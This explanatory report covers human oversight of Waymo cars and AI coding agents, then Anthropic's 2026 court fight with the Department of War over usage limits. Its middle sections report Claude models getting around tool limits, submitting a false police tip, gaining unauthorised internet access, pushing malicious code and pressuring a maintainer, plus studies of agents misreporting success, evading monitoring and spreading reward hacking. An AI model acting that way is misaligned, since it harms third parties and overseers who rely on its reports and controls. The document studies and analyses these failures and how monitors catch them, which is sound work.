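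Waymo made two changes of this sort after the power cut. A sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, so managers can act sooner. Staff can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars there more information and reduces the number of checks. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, the company apologised and said it had also improved staffing for major incidents, but could not say how many people it had added, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The fire department had asked Waymo to connect its software to the city's "avoid the area" messages, but the company would not promise to do so.

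A 2024 state law set a firmer standard by requiring operators, from 1 July 2026, to have a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. By comparison, the dispatcher in the earlier case spent 53 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold.

### Scrutiny of remote staff in 2026

Markey wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer disclosed that some remote assistants worked in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Much of the criticism since then has focused on where these assistants work and which driving licence they hold.

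The complaint about distance is weaker than the one about licences. Waymo put the typical one-way signal delay at 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for its overseas ones. The extra tenth of a second can matter to someone steering a car remotely, but it is trivial for an assistant who takes several seconds to answer. Markey's office acknowledges that no research has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. On the night of the power cut, cars waited for minutes because of the queue for assistance. Licences are relevant because an assistant who advises on American junctions should know American road rules. Waymo says it trains its overseas staff in those rules.

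The software can also act on an assistant's mistake. All seven companies assured Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. But federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from an assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote assistants intervene. Waymo said the figure could reveal its engineering progress to competitors. Independent audits have not provided this information. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance and confirmed that it followed the industry's best practice. According to Waymo, the audit examined training, daily operations and whether staff were advising or driving. A visit on a normal day would reveal little about what happens when hundreds of cars need help at once.

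San Francisco has a similar dispute over stalled cars. California requires companies to report to the CPUC each stop of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without help. Waymo at first claimed that its figures for the power cut were confidential, then released the totals. The city still cannot see where each car stopped or for how long, and it wants this information to plan for an earthquake. It has a strong case, because anyone on the pavement can see a stalled taxi, so the location is hardly a trade secret, and a fire chief needs to know which streets the cars tend to block.

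### Whether fewer human checks made the service safer

Waymo told Markey that over its first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. It gave KQED a figure of 88 per cent for San Francisco alone.

These are large differences, but the letter gives no crash rates, and serious crashes are rare. If human drivers had 0.2 such crashes per million miles (an invented rate), they would have had about 25 over that distance, and Waymo two or three. One more Waymo crash would reduce its advantage from 90 to about 86 per cent. Waymo has driven too few miles to compare deaths, since Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year and about 40,000 people die on the roads, or one death per 80 million miles. At more than four million miles a week, Waymo would double its total in about seven months, which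 should make the comparison more reliable.

The number of human checks probably has little effect on these figures. Assistants do not help with split-second collision avoidance, and Waymo says that better software has steadily reduced requests per mile. The same improvements could also reduce crashes, so a good crash record does not show that removing checks made anyone safer. The record would also omit the harm that the checks did in December, because it does not count delays, such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late.

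In a large power cut, fewer human checks at dark traffic lights should make the service safer, because the documented harm came from waiting and the cars had crossed thousands of dark junctions. After a collision, however, a compulsory human check is worth the delay, because a stationary car may block a lane, but a car that moves may have somebody underneath it.

For the many requests between these two cases, Waymo could use its own logs to decide whether a human check is needed. The software often settles a question before the assistant replies. Reviewers could sample those cases, compare the software's decision with what the assistant would have advised, and judge which was right. If the assistants were rarely right when the software was wrong, Waymo could drop that type of check with little loss. If they often were, it would need enough staff to keep the check working during a power cut.

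## AI agents at work on live computer systems

Coding agents used to request human input far more often than Waymo cars, which do so only when their software is uncertain. Claude Code, which uses Anthropic's Claude model to edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, originally requested approval by default before doing either. Developers could in principle refuse any harmful step, but the requests came so often that many seem to have stopped reading them.

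Companies now supervise agents in several ways, often at the same time:

| Method | When the check happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | Before a step, by the user | People approve out of habit |
| Automatic approval | Before a step, by another AI model | The model misses some harmful steps |
| Restricted environment, or "sandbox" | Before the work, when engineers decide what the agent can reach | Engineers must adapt it to new tasks and may set it up wrongly |
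| Interruption | During the work, by a user who is watching | The user may be looking elsewhere |
| Logs and later review | After the work | Any harm has already happened |

### Permission prompts

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for whole tasks, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless, and some of the rejections of plans are probably matters of taste. Even so, a developer may well think harder about a single plan than about one more command after dozens of others.

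Anthropic also paid for an experiment that measured how many dangerous commands people catch. A research vendor had 1,053 professional testers do coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. They stopped about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Developers protecting their own files might do better, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful.

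Checking every permission prompt properly would take a lot of time. In a study of about 235,000 people, Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If a prompt appeared every two minutes (a hypothetical rate), a user would see 600 a week, and spending one minute on each would take ten hours, half the time spent with the tool. Many users avoid this by switching the checks off, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with no permission prompts.

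### Automatic approval

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier, a second AI model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, takes over most approvals.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how automated checks replace manual approval of Claude's actions. Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because reading changes nothing and the user can review and undo the edits. A classifier screens riskier actions with a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking, then reasons at more length about any the filter flags. It sees the user's instructions and Claude's actions but not Claude's explanations, so Claude cannot persuade it to approve something. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks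 in a row, or 20 in a session, manual approval resumes.

The longer second look reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through, a trade-off Anthropic accepted in return for fewer interruptions. In Anthropic's early tests, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and adding the second stage cut this to 0.4 per cent. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

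Auto mode still did much better than the paid testers, blocking 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. The testers stopped only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943, less than one percentage point more. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

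Anthropic sells the product, and people who choose auto mode may work on different tasks from those who do not, so the second comparison is weaker than the first. Even so, these problems probably do not explain the whole difference between 14 and 89 per cent. That difference is a strong reason to replace a person who approves prompts without reading them, but not one who reads them. Anthropic itself called the switch "arguably a regression" for users who check every action carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

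Better supervision may also speed up the work. Business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25 per cent more proposed code changes, though firms that adopt new features early may be more productive anyway.

### From approving steps to interrupting

Experienced users were giving agents more freedom before Anthropic changed the default. In the company's 2026 study of agent autonomy, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, The Decoder reports. Among people who had used it for about 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent, according to notes on the study by jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent between the user's messages.

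Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* interprets this as a shift from checking each action to stepping in when something looks unusual. The Decoder is more sceptical and points out that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers. The intervention rate nearly doubled, but even experienced users let about ten turns out of eleven run to the end. They had moved from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop control.

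Interrupting works when somebody is watching and can undo the damage. The typical turn lasts only about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Few people will watch a screen for that long. Some actions also take effect too quickly for a person to interrupt. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand units of running software and to delete others, which would have destroyed training jobs in progress. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. To stop them with the interrupt key, a person would have had to read and understand them within moments.

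### Sandboxes and the summer's security tests

A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do even if nobody is watching. An agent with no internet connection cannot attack a website. But many useful tasks need a connection, and engineers must set up the limits correctly.

Several Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests that the company disclosed on 30 July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner about internet access. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection. The models also lacked the cyber safeguards of released products.

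Anthropic found these cases by searching back through its records, beginning with more than 141,000 test runs. A later search covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Reading those at one a minute would take about eight million hours, or a year's work for some 4,500 people. Only software can search records on that scale, and what it finds depends on what engineers tell it to look for.

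Anthropic then added a classifier that monitors tests as they run, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The classifier detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gains internet access. It then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This uses human attention better than asking someone to approve every command, because the person is alerted only to the few events that suggest the sandbox has failed.

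### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

The review of old transcripts also turned up less serious events. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, sorts them into four categories. Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States.

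In Rijo (2026), *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, the "4" refers to categories of workaround rather than individual cases. Rijo notes that Anthropic did not disclose how many incidents occurred, how many transcripts it reviewed, or in what share of runs the behaviour appeared, so outsiders cannot tell whether Claude did such things once in a thousand runs or once in ten million. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal, but this is also hard to check because the company withheld some details to protect the organisations concerned.

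Most of the cases came from the review that began in July. Reviewers started with cybersecurity tests, in which internet access should have been off, then checked runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, including tests where Anthropic had deliberately allowed access. They first looked for incidents as severe as those Anthropic had already disclosed, found none, and then searched for milder ones. This order makes sense for a company worried about serious attacks, but it meant reviewers might not get to a false report to the police for weeks.

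On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Its task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages belonged to a police site on unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Claude wrote "I may have information regarding this case" in the tip form. The website's system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

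Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", though by the dates the delay was 81 days, closer to three months. In that time, a false tip that reached a detective could have wasted hours of work or raised a family's hopes.

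Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. It says it is changing its training to make this less likely. But persistence does not explain the police tip well. The task required the model to act on pages that nobody had chosen, so sooner or later it was likely to find a form that it should not submit. A human reviewer would presumably have refused to approve a false tip about a murder, but nobody could sensibly review every action on thousands of random pages. Engineers could have blocked all form submissions or run the test on copies of the pages, and either precaution would have taken much less work than constant human review.

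After the review, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. The company says these tools blocked every case it described. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because engineers already knew what those cases looked like. A better test would use cases the engineers had never seen, as Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did for auto mode. On attacks that Apollo had kept secret, an improved version of auto mode caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught.

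The suspension also makes some tests less realistic. Anthropic had allowed internet access in them so that it could grade Claude on real tasks, and an agent that behaves well on an imitation website may not behave well on a real one.

### The AI Security Institute's test

A more serious incident occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. During one test, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, including submitting malicious code to a real software project and pressuring its maintainer, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on and cyber safeguards off, and it says no harm resulted.

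In October, the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* described a replay of the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful. A company therefore cannot establish that an agent is safe by asking it what it ought to do.

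Anthropic got a different result in September when it recreated one of its own incidents with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. They took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at rates the company called concerning, and only after stating that their environment was simulated. If that belief caused the behaviour, convincing a model that its target is real should make harmful actions less likely. The institute's replay is evidence against this explanation for Mythos 5, although the scenarios differed. The institute also found that newer Claude models more often said they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of their improvement would carry over to ordinary work.

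Tests can make agents look worse as well as better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its results substantially, and giving it an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially in the opposite direction.

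A company therefore needs to study ordinary use as well. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2 per cent. At those rates, a developer who ran 50 sessions a week would encounter about one case of each per week on average. The false claims of success can mislead anyone who supervises by reading the agent's closing summary.

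### Agent identifiers, monitoring and logs

Before most companies used AI agents daily, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed three ways to make them visible. An *agent identifier* would show other people and systems that they were dealing with an AI agent, and could include details such as who was responsible for the agent. *Real-time monitoring* would flag or block harmful activity as it happened, and *activity logs* would let investigators reconstruct events later.

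By 2026, large AI companies regularly used logs and monitoring, such as Anthropic's transcript searches and classifiers. Much of this is voluntary. For example, the EU's logging duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

Identifiers seem to have made less progress. The Philadelphia police did not know that an AI had written the tip until Anthropic told them. They had the submission and Anthropic had the transcript, a split that *Who Owns This Agent?* describes. If the submission had carried a standard label with a contact address, the website's operators could have reported the problem in July. A malicious user could remove an identifier, but it would still help when companies with nothing to hide make mistakes.

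All three measures reduce privacy somewhat. A coding agent's log may contain a firm's unpublished software, its passwords or a private message that the agent opened while looking for something else. In its comparison of flagged sessions, Anthropic used only accounts whose owners had consented to the use of their data. This protects other customers, but the comparison cannot show whether agents behave differently for those who refused, and they may include the customers with the most sensitive work.

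Chan and colleagues recognised that visibility can also concentrate power. If a few suppliers keep the logs, they can learn how thousands of other businesses work, and a government can demand the records from them. In the October case, the same company, Anthropic, built the model, ran the tests, searched the transcripts and decided what to publish. Independent researchers can do some of this work when records are public, and Zhang's study drew partly on a public collection of coding sessions. For private records, an auditor could inspect a random sample at the company's offices without taking copies away, which would have been enough to count the website incidents.

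### What it would take to review all the code

Much of agents' work on live systems is programming, and the volume of code has grown faster than companies could hire people to review it. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's securities filing, that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct agents and review their code instead of writing it line by line.

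Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 and a reviewer spent 12 seconds on each:

100 lines × 12 seconds = 20 minutes a day

At 45 times the volume, the same attention to each line would take far longer:

4,500 lines × 12 seconds = 15 hours a day

A company with 100 engineers would need 188 people reviewing code for eight hours a day. If each engineer reviewed code for four hours a day, they could either spend 3.2 seconds on each line or read about 27 per cent of the code at the old pace.

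Even this reduced effort could be enough if the code were much better. The number of faults that get through would stay at or below its 2024 level only if the fault rate, multiplied by the share of faults that reviewers miss, fell to one forty-fifth of what it was then. Automated tests and AI reviewers can help lower both. Lines of code are also a crude measure of how much review is needed. A thousand lines of routine tests need less attention than ten lines that control payments, so a sensible firm would assign its reviewers to the payment code.

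Google DeepMind reported more human involvement. In October 2026 it said that about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Steering can mean anything from a short instruction to a careful reading, so this figure does not measure how much review the code received. Exempting a small share of changes would do little to limit the workload if the total grew sharply. If a firm's changes increased 45-fold and 88 per cent still needed a person, people would have to deal with about 40 times as many as before.

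### Cheating that spreads between agents

Auto mode, permission prompts and most safety tests check one agent at a time, but companies increasingly run agents in teams where each can see what the others have done. Reward hacking means getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents learn it from one another. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, and registered the plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable results.

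Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a checker accept a teammate's cheat. The cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

A company that tested its agents separately could therefore badly underestimate how often they would cheat in service. Suppose that 2 in 100 cheat when tested alone, and that in service half of all the agents have a cheating neighbour. At Vaid's rates, about 23 in 100 would cheat. Each individual test would have been correct, but none would have covered an agent with a cheating neighbour.

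Vaid also found that rejecting the first cheat gave little protection. An agent that sees a rejected cheat still learns that the method exists. Any checker that blocks an action but leaves the attempt where other agents can read it has this problem. Auto mode checks a helper agent's instructions when another agent gives it work, and checks its full history when it hands back the results. If the second check finds a problem, auto mode attaches a warning but still passes the results on. Nobody has published a test of whether such warnings stop a habit from spreading.

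The experiments used set tasks, so the rates on a company's own systems could be much lower or higher. A company could measure its own rate by making one agent in a test team attempt a cheat, rejecting the attempt, and counting how many of the other agents copy it over the next day. It could then repeat the trial with the rejected attempt hidden from the other agents.

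## A supplier's limits on military use: Anthropic and the US Department of War

Anthropic found Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police by searching its own records. It could not check the US Department of Defense's use of Claude this way because it cannot see what military users ask Claude to do. For military use, it relied on its usage policy, the contract terms that restrict what customers may do with its model. In early 2026, a dispute over two of those terms led to a ban across the federal government, two lawsuits and two conflicting rulings.

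### Google's weapons pledge

Google had already tried a different kind of limit. In June 2018, after thousands of its employees signed a protest letter, it said it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that at first used AI to identify objects in drone footage. It also pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

Other contractors continued the work, and Maven grew into the targeting system that US forces used in Iran. Google removed its pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values. Google was free to remove the pledge because it had made no such promise to a customer.

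### From security clearance to ultimatum

Anthropic chose to work with the military and to limit how the military could use its model, Claude. The department began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by Judge Rita Lin on 27 August, gives the fullest account of what followed.

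From March 2025, the department used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Before March 2026, the department had recorded no concern that Anthropic might be a supply-chain risk.

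The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Department of War discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers in a memorandum that ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

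On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise the department's systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

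Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though he gave the department and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

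The paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By then, US forces were at war with Iran and were using Maven, which drew on Claude.

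### Anthropic's case for the two limits

Anthropic's objection to lethal autonomous warfare was mainly about reliability. It told the department that Claude was not yet dependable enough for this use, given how grave a mistake could be. Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and were not meant to second-guess the department's expertise in running operations.

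The company argued that AI enables surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". For example, US agencies have bought phone location records from data brokers without a warrant. This threatened privacy less when people had to study the records themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst needs an hour to work out one person's movements and contacts. Covering a million people would take roughly 500 analysts a year. A small staff using an AI model could do the same work quickly, and "any lawful use" would allow it unless Congress changed the law.

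A more reliable model could one day resolve the objection to autonomous warfare, but not the objection to mass surveillance, because it would make such surveillance easier.

### The department's case against a supplier's veto

The department mainly argued that military decisions belong to officials who answer to the president, Congress and the courts. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the operational uncertainty created when the supplier of an essential AI system reserves control over lawful military uses.

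The best evidence for this objection comes from the negotiations. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Reaching the right executive by phone could take longer than the minute or so the Patriot crew had in 2003.

Nobody was proposing to run a Patriot battery with Claude, and missile defence might not have counted as lethal autonomous warfare, but a commander would need to know before a battle whether it did. If the department bought models from five suppliers, each with its own limits, its officers would have to keep track of which limits applied to which model, and its lawyers might interpret a term differently from the company that wrote it.

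These are good reasons for the department to buy from another supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch, and nobody disputed in court that it was free to do so. But these reasons do not justify stopping a contractor from using Claude in unrelated work, and the department later conceded that no statute had authorised Hegseth to order that.

### Limits that Anthropic could not check

Lin found that the limits on the department were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see how the department used its model. Once Claude was running on the department's systems, the company could not read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

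Anthropic had therefore secured a promise of restraint but could not see or control how Claude was used. If an official had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, the company might have had a claim for breach of contract. But it would first have had to find out about it, perhaps from a leak, a news report or one of its partners.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record said that an Anthropic executive had raised concerns with Palantir, a contractor, about Claude's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to the use.

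Michael still cited the episode as a reason to doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. A supplier that cannot see how customers use its model has to ask them, and in this case the department treated the question as a warning sign.

Anthropic's lack of access also undermined the department's argument. Michael first told Lin's court that the company might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. After Anthropic explained that it had no access to deployed models, the government argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. The department reduces that risk by testing each new version and deciding whether to install it, though testers can miss a fault that appears only in rare conditions. They can miss such faults in other suppliers' models too, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

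The monitor's scores could make it possible to check compliance with such limits without giving a company access to military secrets. For example, an inspector with the necessary clearance could examine the highest-scoring prompts and a random sample of the rest, then tell Congress how many had broken each limit. The inspector could use the random sample to estimate how many violations the monitor missed.

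### Two statutes and two courts

The department had excluded Anthropic under two laws that grant different powers, as the company noted in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). One designation rested on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns the department's national security systems, and the other on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review orders under the 2018 law, so the company filed one case there and another in California on 9 March.

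The first decisions differed. On 26 March, Lin suspended the measures before her while the case continued, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the other designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtains vital AI during a war.

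The final rulings, on 27 August and 25 September, differed on nearly every point that they shared:

| Question | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Which law applied? | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk? | An adversary | Any person |
| What conduct counts? | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion | Manipulating a product so as to deny its function, even with good motives |
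| Why did the department act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, it needed one before the measures took effect | Yes, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Could the department have done less? | It did not show that it had considered milder measures | It could choose a clean break |
| What was the result? | Lin set the designation aside | The exclusion stands |

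### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin read § 3252 as a law against covert acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued for them for months, which gave no reason to expect sabotage. In her view, a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or insisting on a contract term.

The department had also skipped safeguards in the law and in its own regulations. The law required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters did not discuss any. The regulations called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the department used one from Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael completed it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

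Lin based her free speech finding largely on the officials' own words. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth accused the company of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling". Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against protected speech. She also found that it had denied Anthropic due process, because the company could easily have corrected the mistaken belief that it had a way into deployed models if officials had asked before acting.

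Finally, she found the designation arbitrary. The government's reasons had changed during the case, and its continuing contract talks did not fit its claim that the company was a hostile threat. Officials later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work.

Lin accepted some of Anthropic's arguments but rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company. Her order leaves the department free to stop using Claude through ordinary contract decisions.

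### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the department

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* gives the opinion's citation as 192 F.4th 537. The majority concluded that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. The two judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's noble intentions, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

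The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no back door or remote off switch, but focused on the next version of Claude, whose behaviour the company would shape through training. The department could keep an old, tested version, but that version would eventually fall behind, and the judges wrote that the department could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". They also accepted that Hegseth could exclude Claude completely instead of examining every contractor's use of it, a process that would have brought delay, expense and uncertainty.

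Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She pointed out that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, which would exclude an honest contract restriction. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

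If a company trained its next model to refuse to choose human targets and told the department, this could count, under the majority's reading, as manipulating the product to deny one of its functions. Most large AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, so a future secretary could threaten almost any of them. The secretary would still have to support a finding of national security risk, but the majority accepted a four-page memorandum even though the government had stopped defending the memorandum's main technical claim in the other court.

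Much of the disagreement comes from the courts applying different statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in § 3252. The courts also judged different acts, because Lin reviewed the ban on all federal use and the order to contractors as well as a designation.

The evidence that the government retaliated against Anthropic for its speech is mixed. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum that let it avoid the designation by accepting a contract term. This supports the D.C. Circuit's view that the company's refusal caused the designation. It also suggests that acceptance would have prevented the designation, although Lin thought otherwise because the government later said it would have feared hidden changes whatever the contract allowed. However, the refusal does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from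 doing unrelated business with Anthropic, or why Michael counted its press statements as a security risk. Lin's finding of retaliation is therefore stronger for the broad orders of 27 February than for the narrower exclusion that the D.C. Circuit reviewed.

### The price of refusing

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million. By that estimate, keeping its two limits could have cost the company ten times the value of the agreement or more.

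The estimate assumed that the government would enforce every measure, but Lin's orders prevented that. The government argued that Anthropic's revenue growth in the spring showed the company had suffered little harm. Lin gave this argument little weight because her injunction was already in force. Even so, more than 100 business customers had told the company they were worried about being associated with it.

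*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, criticises the court's ruling for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors less certain of their position. A small company that depends on defence work might accept any term to avoid being labelled a supply-chain risk, even if it expected to win in court a year later.

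### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that the department denied it the notice that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions.

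The meaning of "manipulate" is likely to be central. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own record describes the threats the law was meant to address. One advantage of the majority's approach is that legislators voted on the text, not on individual members' statements about it. But the dictionary gives "manipulate" both a neutral and a dishonest sense, and the surrounding words in the law favour the dishonest one.

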